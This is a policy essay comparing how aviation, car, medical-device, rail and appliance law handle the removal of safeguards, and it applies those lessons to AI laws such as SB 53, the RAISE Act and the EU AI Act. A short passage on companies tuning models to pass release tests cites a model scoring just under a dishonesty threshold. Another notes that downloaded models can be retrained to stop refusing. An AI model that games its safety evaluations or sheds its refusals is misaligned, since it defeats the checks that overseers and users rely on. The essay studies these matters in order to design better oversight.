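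In 2012 the FAA replaced "changed product" with "change and areas affected by the change". The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) says this matched what the agency had always intended, because it never aimed to certify the entire aircraft again. Limiting the scope keeps the work manageable, but it depends on someone correctly identifying what a change affects, which is harder for a system like MCAS that spans two certification plans.

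The rule would not have required Boeing to compare the certified version of MCAS with the system's first design, which was never certified. Even for an aircraft already in service, a later version could lose a safety layer and still comply if the rules never required that layer.

Congress responded to the crashes by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act requires airliner makers to give the FAA the design details and failure modes of any system that can alter the flight path without a pilot's command, and to report later changes to it. For critical design features, the FAA may not delegate its findings until it has checked the maker's assumptions about how people will respond. These requirements address what went wrong with MCAS more directly than the changed-product rule does.

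Congress also told the FAA to revise its process so that it evaluates changes as part of the whole aircraft. As of August 2026, the wording of section 21.101 did not reflect this reform and still referred to the change and the areas it affects. The section's only amendment since the crashes, in February 2024, did not change the tests for significance. The FAA can improve its guidance and practice without rewriting the section.

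### Cars

Section 30122 of the US transport code is the closest American law comes to a ban on removing a car's safeguards. U.S. Code's *Making safety devices and elements inoperative* (2023) forbids manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses to "knowingly make inoperative" a safety device or design element installed on a vehicle to comply with a federal safety standard. FindLaw's *Making safety devices and elements inoperative* includes an exception for a business that reasonably believes the vehicle will be used only for testing or a similar purpose during maintenance or repair while the device is off. The Secretary of Transportation may grant exemptions and define "make inoperative".

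A carmaker that leaves a safeguard out of its next model has not made an installed device inoperative, because the new car never had the device. The new car only has to meet the standards that apply to it. US carmakers certify this themselves, and they have no general duty to tell buyers which safeguards the previous model had.

The ban would therefore not have applied to Tesla's missing steering controller. It probably didn't apply to the software updates that stopped Tesla's cars from using their radar either. The radar was already installed, but no federal standard required it. A company that used software to disable a seat belt or airbag fitted to meet a standard, however, could break the law without touching the part.

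If a weakened safeguard turns out to be dangerous, NHTSA can seek a recall for a safety defect even if the car meets every standard. This is a useful backstop, but it comes after the car is on the road. NHTSA also has to show an unreasonable risk, and showing that the car is less safe than last year's model isn't enough on its own.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which covers vehicle software, entered into force on 22 January 2021. It applies in countries that have adopted it, including those of the EU, but not in the United States. Where it applies, an authority approves a vehicle type before the maker can sell it, so the approved type serves as the baseline.

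The maker must first show that it has a system for managing updates. The certificate for this system lasts up to three years, according to slides on the regulation by Intecs Solutions (2021). For every update, the maker must then assess whether the change affects the existing approval or requires an extension, as itemis' *UNECE R156* explains. This includes updates that a workshop installs by cable. The maker must also record whether an update alters other systems needed for safe operation. Before installation, the maker must tell the user what the update is for and how it changes the car's functions.

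Under this rule, a maker that silently removed a warning chime through a software update would have to explain more than a maker in the United States. But the maker writes the notice, and could describe the change as "improved alerts". The regulation also covers only software, so the rules for approving the vehicle and its steering would have to catch the omission of a second steering controller at the factory.

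The software of each approval-relevant system can have an identification number, called an RXSWIN, which an investigator can compare before and after an update. If the number has changed, something relevant to the approval has probably changed too. The software may have changed even if the number hasn't, because a maker can alter it without affecting the approval. The duties around these numbers have also needed clarification, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* describes a question about whether the amended regulation requires makers to assign one for every approval they assess during an update.

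### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. After clearance, the maker needs a new review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or that majorly alters the intended use. In its 2017 guidance on software, the FDA tells makers to ask, among other things, whether a change creates or modifies a risk that could cause significant harm, and whether it modifies an existing measure that controls such a risk. Weakening an alarm would count as modifying such a measure.

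The maker first decides whether a change to its device needs a new review. If it decides that none is needed, it keeps a record of its reasons, and the public normally sees nothing. The FDA's guidance asks the maker to compare the changed device with the version the FDA last cleared, not the one the maker last sold. This prevents a maker from splitting a large change into small ones and judging each only against the version before it.

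The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, shows why such comparisons should cover safeguards as well as functions. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks that could stop a dangerous dose. The maker left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Between 1985 and 1987, six patients are known to have received massive overdoses. Some of the same software errors had existed on the Therac-20, but its interlocks kept them from hurting anyone.

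AI devices create a new problem for this system because their makers may want to retrain them often. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, which contains a description of the maker's planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

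Suppose a program finds 92% of strokes on brain scans. Its maker plans to retrain it on images from new scanners, and promises to release an update only if it finds at least 91% of strokes on a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than before. Under this plan, the maker can release an update that finds 93% and meets the false-alarm limit, but not one that finds 90%. The maker also can't use the plan to release a version that detects tumours, because the plan didn't describe that change.

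If the plan allowed each update to lower detection by one percentage point, five updates could take it from 92% to 87%. A fixed minimum of 91% prevents that. The test scans also need to include difficult cases and all the groups of patients who will use the device.

Such a plan is faster than repeated review and gives the maker a reason to choose its tests before it sees the results, but the FDA has to judge tests for software that doesn't exist yet. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, recommended replacing the clearance process, in which the FDA compares new devices with older ones. One reason was that regulators had never assessed the safety of many of the older devices.

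### French railways

French rail engineers use a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), which requires a new transport system to present no more total risk than an equivalent existing one. Because the limit applies to total risk, a designer may weaken one part if another compensates.

Imagine a city replacing a metro line that has drivers with a driverless one. It loses a person who might see someone on the track, but adds doors along the platform edge. These are invented injury figures per 100 million journeys:

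| Hazard | Old line | New line |
|---|---|---|
| Falls onto the track | 10 | 1 |
| Collisions between trains | 2 | 1 |
| Injuries from doors | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

The new line passes GAMAB because total injuries fall by almost half. A rule against removing any safeguard would have required keeping the driver and might have blocked a safer design. But door injuries double, and they may mostly affect older or disabled passengers who need longer to board. GAMAB alone doesn't determine whether that is fair.

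The comparison also depends on choosing a good reference system, because a new line achieves little by matching a badly designed old one. But as operators build safer systems, these can become the reference for later ones, so the required level of safety can rise without a new law.

For an urban line, the operator submits a safety case, an independent assessor checks it, and the state decides whether the line can open. All three have to rely heavily on calculations because serious accidents are rare. If the old line had one fatal accident every ten years, the new one would have to run for about 30 years without one before its record alone could show, with the usual 95% confidence, that it was no worse.

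### Appliance efficiency

In US appliance law, Congress explicitly barred the Department of Energy from amending a standard to let a covered product use more energy. Lawyers call this an anti-backsliding rule. It concerns energy and water use, not injuries.

A dispute over central air conditioners tested the ban. In January 2001 the department set a minimum efficiency rating of 13 for most of them, then tried to lower it to 12 before the higher standard took effect. A federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that it could not, so in that case the ban worked as Congress had intended.

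But the anti-backsliding rule binds the regulator, not the manufacturer. If the minimum is 13 and a company's current model achieves 18, its next model can achieve 13 and still be legal. Buyers would lose more efficiency than the department had tried to take away, and the rule would not prevent this. Such a rule can also preserve a bad standard, because a regulator that discovers it set the standard too high may need Congress to lower it.

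### What each design would catch

The differences are clearest for a product that has two backup layers, loses one, and still meets every written standard.

| Law | Main design | Baseline | Treatment of the lost layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear | Approval before the change | Updated safety report | Needs approval if the report relies on the layer |
| US medical devices | Approval before the change | Version last cleared | Needs review if safety could be significantly affected |
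| UN vehicle software | Approval before the change | Approved vehicle type | Needs approval only if the update affects the type approval |
| French railways | Comparison of overall safety | Equivalent existing system | Allowed if other measures compensate |
| US aircraft | Fixed floor, with approval | Applicable rules | Allowed if the FAA finds that the change complies |
| US cars | Fixed floor | Federal standards | Allowed in a new model |
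| US appliances | Fixed floor for the regulator | Existing standard | Not covered |

Of these designs, only approval reliably ensures that someone outside the company sees a removal before it takes effect. It is also the most expensive to run, and it can delay changes that improve safety as well as those that weaken it. The NRC, the FDA and the vehicle authorities limit the workload by letting the company first decide which of its changes need review. If a company misjudges a change or wants to avoid a review, the regulator may therefore not learn of the change until an inspector reads the file.

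Comparing overall safety gives engineers the most freedom and comes closest to what the public cares about, how many people get hurt. But it needs a trustworthy measure of total risk. French engineers can draw on decades of experience with similar trains, while a company with a new kind of product may have no comparable record and could make almost any trade look favourable by overestimating the replacement's benefit.

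A fixed minimum standard is easier to enforce because an inspector needs only the new product and the standard. It also avoids penalising a maker for having once exceeded the legal requirement. If every extra safeguard became compulsory in all later models, some makers would hesitate to add one. However, a maker can remove any protection above the minimum without a legal duty to explain why, and for new technology the minimum may be low or missing.

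## Should AI regulators require non-regression?

A nuclear operator usually needs a regulator's permission to remove a backup safety system, but AI developers rarely need permission to remove a safeguard. A non-regression rule would require developers to make each new version at least as safe as the last, or to justify any loss of safety. Current AI law mostly covers the documents in which companies describe their safeguards, so a company can usually drop a safeguard lawfully if it keeps those documents up to date.

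### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define "material modification".

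A company may therefore drop a safeguard that its framework promises, as long as it revises the framework and publishes its reasons. No official has to agree with those reasons. If the framework promises only "appropriate mitigations", the company could probably remove a classifier without revising the framework.

The company must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. The report must summarise the company's risk assessments, but it doesn't have to compare the new version with the last. Since an output classifier sits outside the model, the company could argue that removing it does not modify the model.

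SB 53 also covers only a few hazards. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control. A company that removed a classifier protecting suicidal users would not have to notify anyone under this law.

The law is stricter about lying, so a company that removed its bioweapons classifier and kept advertising it could be liable for a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The law also protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It does not protect them for tipping off journalists, which is how the public learned about Tesla's steering controller.

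A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Gallagher doubts that this deters anyone, and notes that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year (about $1 million every 26 minutes) in early 2026.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same 30-day rule as California's law, so a company could drop a safeguard in the same way. However, New York requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires them to describe only how they approach it. New York frameworks will therefore probably include more safeguards, and companies will more often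 have to explain a removal publicly. Repeat violations can cost $3 million each. A new state office may also add reporting requirements, so it could require a list of removed safeguards without a new law.

Both laws face federal opposition. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding such laws without creating a federal requirement for safety frameworks.

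### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must have a system assessed again after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A provider that removed a check for bias could need a new assessment even if it announced the removal. The European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone these rules beyond their original start date of August 2026, so they may not yet apply to a given product. They would not normally cover a general chatbot.

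Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to assess and reduce large-scale risks. According to Commission guidelines quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research nonprofit, this duty lasts for the model's whole life, which begins with its first large training run and includes all later development by the same company. A company therefore remains responsible for a model after retraining and renaming it.

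Under METR's template, which is based on the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, a company reviews its framework at least once a year. It also repeats its full risk assessment when a material change affects the model's configuration or the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Removing an important classifier could well be such a change.

The Code also lets a company skip some work, such as giving outside evaluators access, if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the company must know of no difference between the two models, including in their safeguards, that would materially raise the risk. A company that dropped a classifier might lose this exemption. It could still lawfully release the model in the EU, even if the model were less safe than the previous version, provided a full assessment found the remaining risk acceptable. Disclosing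 the removal would not be enough on its own.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published a voluntary accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #83*. The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies have since agreed to some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee.

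None of these deadlines requires a company to compare a new version with an old one, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that dropped a safeguard would break no law by ignoring the accord, even if it didn't disclose the change.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Can a company drop a safeguard if it discloses the change? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Yes |
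| RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force; the Code is voluntary | Only if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Start date under revision | Only after a new assessment, if the change is substantial |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Yes |

### Four possible rules

Suppose a chatbot receives a million harmful requests a month. The model gives harmful answers to 0.8% of them, and an output classifier catches three-quarters of those answers, so 2,000 reach users. For the next version, the company improves the model's training and cuts the rate of harmful answers to 0.4%. It also removes the classifier, which delayed each reply by 200 milliseconds, or two seconds a day for someone who sends ten messages. Now 4,000 harmful answers reach users each month.

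Under a notify-and-justify rule, the company could drop the classifier and announce that better training had halved the model's harmful answers, making a separate check unnecessary. The figure would be true, but readers would not learn that twice as many harmful answers now reached users. To be useful, a notice would have to give the finished product's rate of harmful answers before and after the change, and be published before the release. Under a 30-day rule like California's, about 2,000 extra harmful answers could reach users before anyone read the explanation.

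**A regulator could require proof of overall non-inferiority.** The finished product's harmful-response rate rises from 0.2% to 0.4%, so the new version should fail a test with a margin of 0.1 percentage points. It could pass with a margin of 0.5 points, even though the rate doubles. The company could still drop the classifier if it first trained the model to be as safe alone as the old product was. Showing this within the 0.1-point margin would take about 24,700 prompts per version.

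To stop small losses from adding up, the regulator would also have to compare every version with a fixed baseline.

**Regulators could require companies to keep named safeguards unless the regulator approves a substitute.** If output classifiers were on the list, a company would have to keep its classifier or propose a substitute, perhaps a faster check that reads the model's internal activity. This would keep a second layer of defence against attacks that nobody had thought to test. But the company could comply while raising the classifier's threshold until it almost never intervened, so the list would need to specify performance, such as catching 75% of the model's harmful answers. Even that could penalise an improvement, because the few harmful answers a better-trained model still gives may be harder to catch.

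**Regulators could require companies to give auditors the old version for a fixed time.** The company could remove the classifier immediately, but would have to keep the whole old product, including the weights, classifier, threshold and system prompt, available for, say, a year. An auditor could send the same prompts to both versions and find that the rate of harmful answers had doubled. The auditor could also run the new model with the old classifier. If the classifier still caught three-quarters of the harmful answers, the rate would be 0.1%, half that of the old product. The company would then have to explain why saving 200 milliseconds justified a rate four times as high. However, the auditor would find this out only after the release, and the rule would not oblige the company to act on it.

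| Rule | Can the company drop the classifier? | What happens to the 2,000 extra harmful answers a month? |
|---|---|---|
| Notify and justify | Yes | They continue unless the notice leads to pressure that changes the company's mind |
| Prove non-inferiority | Not with a 0.1-point margin | The rule prevents them if the tests resemble real use |
| Keep named safeguards | Only with an approved substitute | The rule prevents them if the substitute works as well |
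| Give auditors the old version | Yes | They continue until an auditor finds them and someone acts |

Notice and auditor access would work well together, because auditors would know what to look for and could check it. Both would burden developers fairly little, and neither would delay a real improvement. Requiring approval or proof before release is easier to defend for hazards such as biological weapons, where one failure could kill many people and finding out after release is too late.

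### Arguments for a rule

Users can't see when a company removes a safety classifier, so they are unlikely to punish the company for it. One reply is that this justifies requiring the company to tell users about the removal, but not forbidding it. That argument is persuasive when users bear the risk themselves. But disclosure doesn't help the victim of a weapon that someone else built with a chatbot's advice, because the victim had no chance to choose a different product.

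Competition also gives companies a reason to weaken safeguards. Gallagher quotes a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard their scaling policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher identifies three gaps in the law: weak minimum standards, no independent verification, and no barrier to weakening commitments. Gallagher's argument is about commitments, but companies face the same pressure to weaken a classifier that slows every reply.

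A non-regression rule would relieve only part of this pressure, because it only requires each company to keep the safeguards it already had. A competitor that never had a classifier wouldn't have to add one, so it could stay 200 milliseconds faster. Kaplan's complaint is an argument for a minimum standard that applies to every company.

The old version also gives regulators a standard they don't have to invent. According to Gallagher, Dean Ball has argued that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that SB 53's flexibility is arguably a strength. Comparing versions avoids some of this difficulty, because deciding whether the new chatbot is worse than the old one is easier than deciding how safe a chatbot should be.

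But matching the old version may not be enough. Suppose both versions help with 0.2% of weapons requests, but the old model's instructions contain errors and the new model's work. The harmful-response rate is the same, but the new model is much more dangerous. The rule could also treat an old product as acceptable when nobody had checked whether it was.

### Arguments against a rule

The most serious objection is that a non-regression requirement penalizes the companies that promise most. If one company has ten safeguards and another has three, the first needs permission to drop to nine, while the second can keep its three. The first company's lawyer might then advise against trying an eleventh, in case it proved useless and the company could not remove it. Published promises could also become vaguer, like those in Anthropic's legal compliance framework.

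A regulator could make non-regression less likely to discourage new safeguards by letting companies register each one as a trial that becomes part of the baseline only after six months. Companies might then label everything a trial, so the regulator would have to limit renewals. It could instead enforce only a common minimum, which would no longer discourage companies from doing more but would let them remove any safeguard above the minimum. A regulator probably can't entirely avoid this trade-off between encouraging new safeguards and protecting existing ones.

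A rule could also preserve obsolete safeguards and block safer designs with fewer parts. OpenAI's safe completions method appears to be safer, but it would have broken a rule that protected refusals. A similar rule for sensors could have made it harder for Waymo to remove 16 cameras. These are good arguments against requiring a fixed list of safeguards, but much weaker ones against requiring a comparison of overall safety, which would let a company remove any part it could show it did not need.

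Companies might respond to the rule by launching weak first versions. Suppose a chatbot's harmful-response rate starts at 1%, improves to 0.2%, and later slips back to 0.9%. The company has complied if the baseline is the launch version, but has broken the rule if the baseline is the best version so far, even though a competitor that never got below 0.9% has not. An AI regulator could partly avoid the problem of weak first versions by comparing a company's first chatbot with similar products already on sale, an approach French railway engineers use for their own systems.

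Finally, companies can train for a test if they know it will decide whether they may release a product. Gallagher reports that xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49% on the dishonesty test, just under the 50% limit in xAI's own policy. The score alone doesn't show that xAI aimed for the limit, but a company with a release at stake would have a strong reason to. Using private prompts and changing them with each new version would make training for the test harder, as long as all the versions being compared were tested on the same prompts.

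### When one hazard improves and another gets worse

A new version will often be safer in some ways and less safe in others. Here is an invented example of harmful answers per month:

| Hazard | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Help with fraud | 1,500 | 700 |
| Encouragement of self-harm | 400 | 700 |
| Help with weapons | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The total number of harmful answers falls by a quarter, so the new version passes a simple test of overall safety. But answers that encourage self-harm rise by 75%. The new version gives 800 fewer fraud answers and 300 more self-harm answers, so it is an improvement only if the regulator considers one self-harm answer less harmful than about 2.7 fraud answers (800 divided by 300).

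Any exact weight would be hard to defend. A simpler approach is to set a separate limit for each hazard that can kill people, and let companies trade off the less serious hazards against each other. However, each limit needs its own large sample, and adding limits makes a version more likely to fail one by chance.

### Emergencies

Sometimes a company has to remove a safeguard quickly. If attackers find an input that makes a safety classifier reveal other users' conversations, waiting a month for approval to switch the classifier off would do more harm than good.

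A rule could let the company act at once, notify the regulator soon afterwards and then restore or replace the safeguard by a fixed date. The notification deadline could follow existing law. For critical safety incidents, the RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report, and SB 53 gives them 15 days. Both require a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The date for restoring or replacing the safeguard matters more than the notification deadline, because without it a company could leave an emergency measure in place for years.

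### Models that anyone can download

With downloadable models, auditors already have the old version, and the developer can't take it away. But the developer also can't stop people from running the model without a classifier or retraining it until it stops refusing. The Commission guidelines that METR quotes count later development as part of a model's lifecycle only if it is done by the original provider or on its behalf, so a copy altered by anyone else would presumably not count.

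A rule could still apply to each new set of weights the developer publishes. The tests should cover both the bare model and the model after someone has cheaply retrained it to remove its refusals, since some users will do that. The tests have to come before the release because the developer can't recall the copies afterwards. Audits after the release would therefore offer much less protection than they would for a chatbot on the company's own servers.

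### Small companies

California's lawmakers exempted smaller firms from most of SB 53. They first set a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening startups, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and later raised it to $500 million to address opposition, according to another Assembly analysis. The exemption makes sense for catastrophic risks if only the largest companies build the most dangerous models, but it makes less sense for other harms. For example, a small company that runs a companion chatbot for teenagers could remove its self-harm classifier without having to notify anyone.

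At one cent per answer, sending 24,700 comparison prompts to each of two versions would cost only about $500. Human review is more expensive, because a reviewer who spends two minutes on each answer needs about 33 hours to check 1,000 of them, and weapons questions need specialists. A reasonable compromise would require every company to give notice, but require full testing only from companies whose products have many users or pose a serious hazard.

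Many small companies also build their products on a larger developer's model. They can't keep the old version of that model available because they never had its weights, so a requirement to preserve it would have to apply to the developer.

### Who should run the tests

The company has the best access to both versions but also the strongest interest in a favorable result. Outside auditors are the obvious alternative, but the companies that signed the White House Accord have a lot of freedom in choosing them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might have helped design the safeguards under review, or might agree to leave the main risks out of its report. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism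 is fair. Another auditor similarly argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

Desai also warns that an expensive process would exclude smaller developers. Lawmakers have already yielded once to objections about cost and burden. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped the requirement to address opposition, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

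Good auditors can't make up for a standard that requires little. Gallagher argues that an auditor hired by Anthropic would probably find that the company had followed its legally binding framework, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to follow. Gallagher prefers the arrangement in US accounting, where an independent board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. If companies could choose among these bodies, some bodies might compete by being lenient, so the government would have to be willing to withdraw their licences.

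For comparing versions, it would be safer if the regulator assigned the auditor and the company paid. The auditor would keep the prompts private and repeat the tests when the product changed. Desai describes a new certification for AI agents that includes retesting every quarter, so repeated testing is already commercially possible. The contract would also have to cover the old version by name, because an auditor who sees only the new chatbot could confirm that it meets every internal standard without learning that it used to have a classifier.
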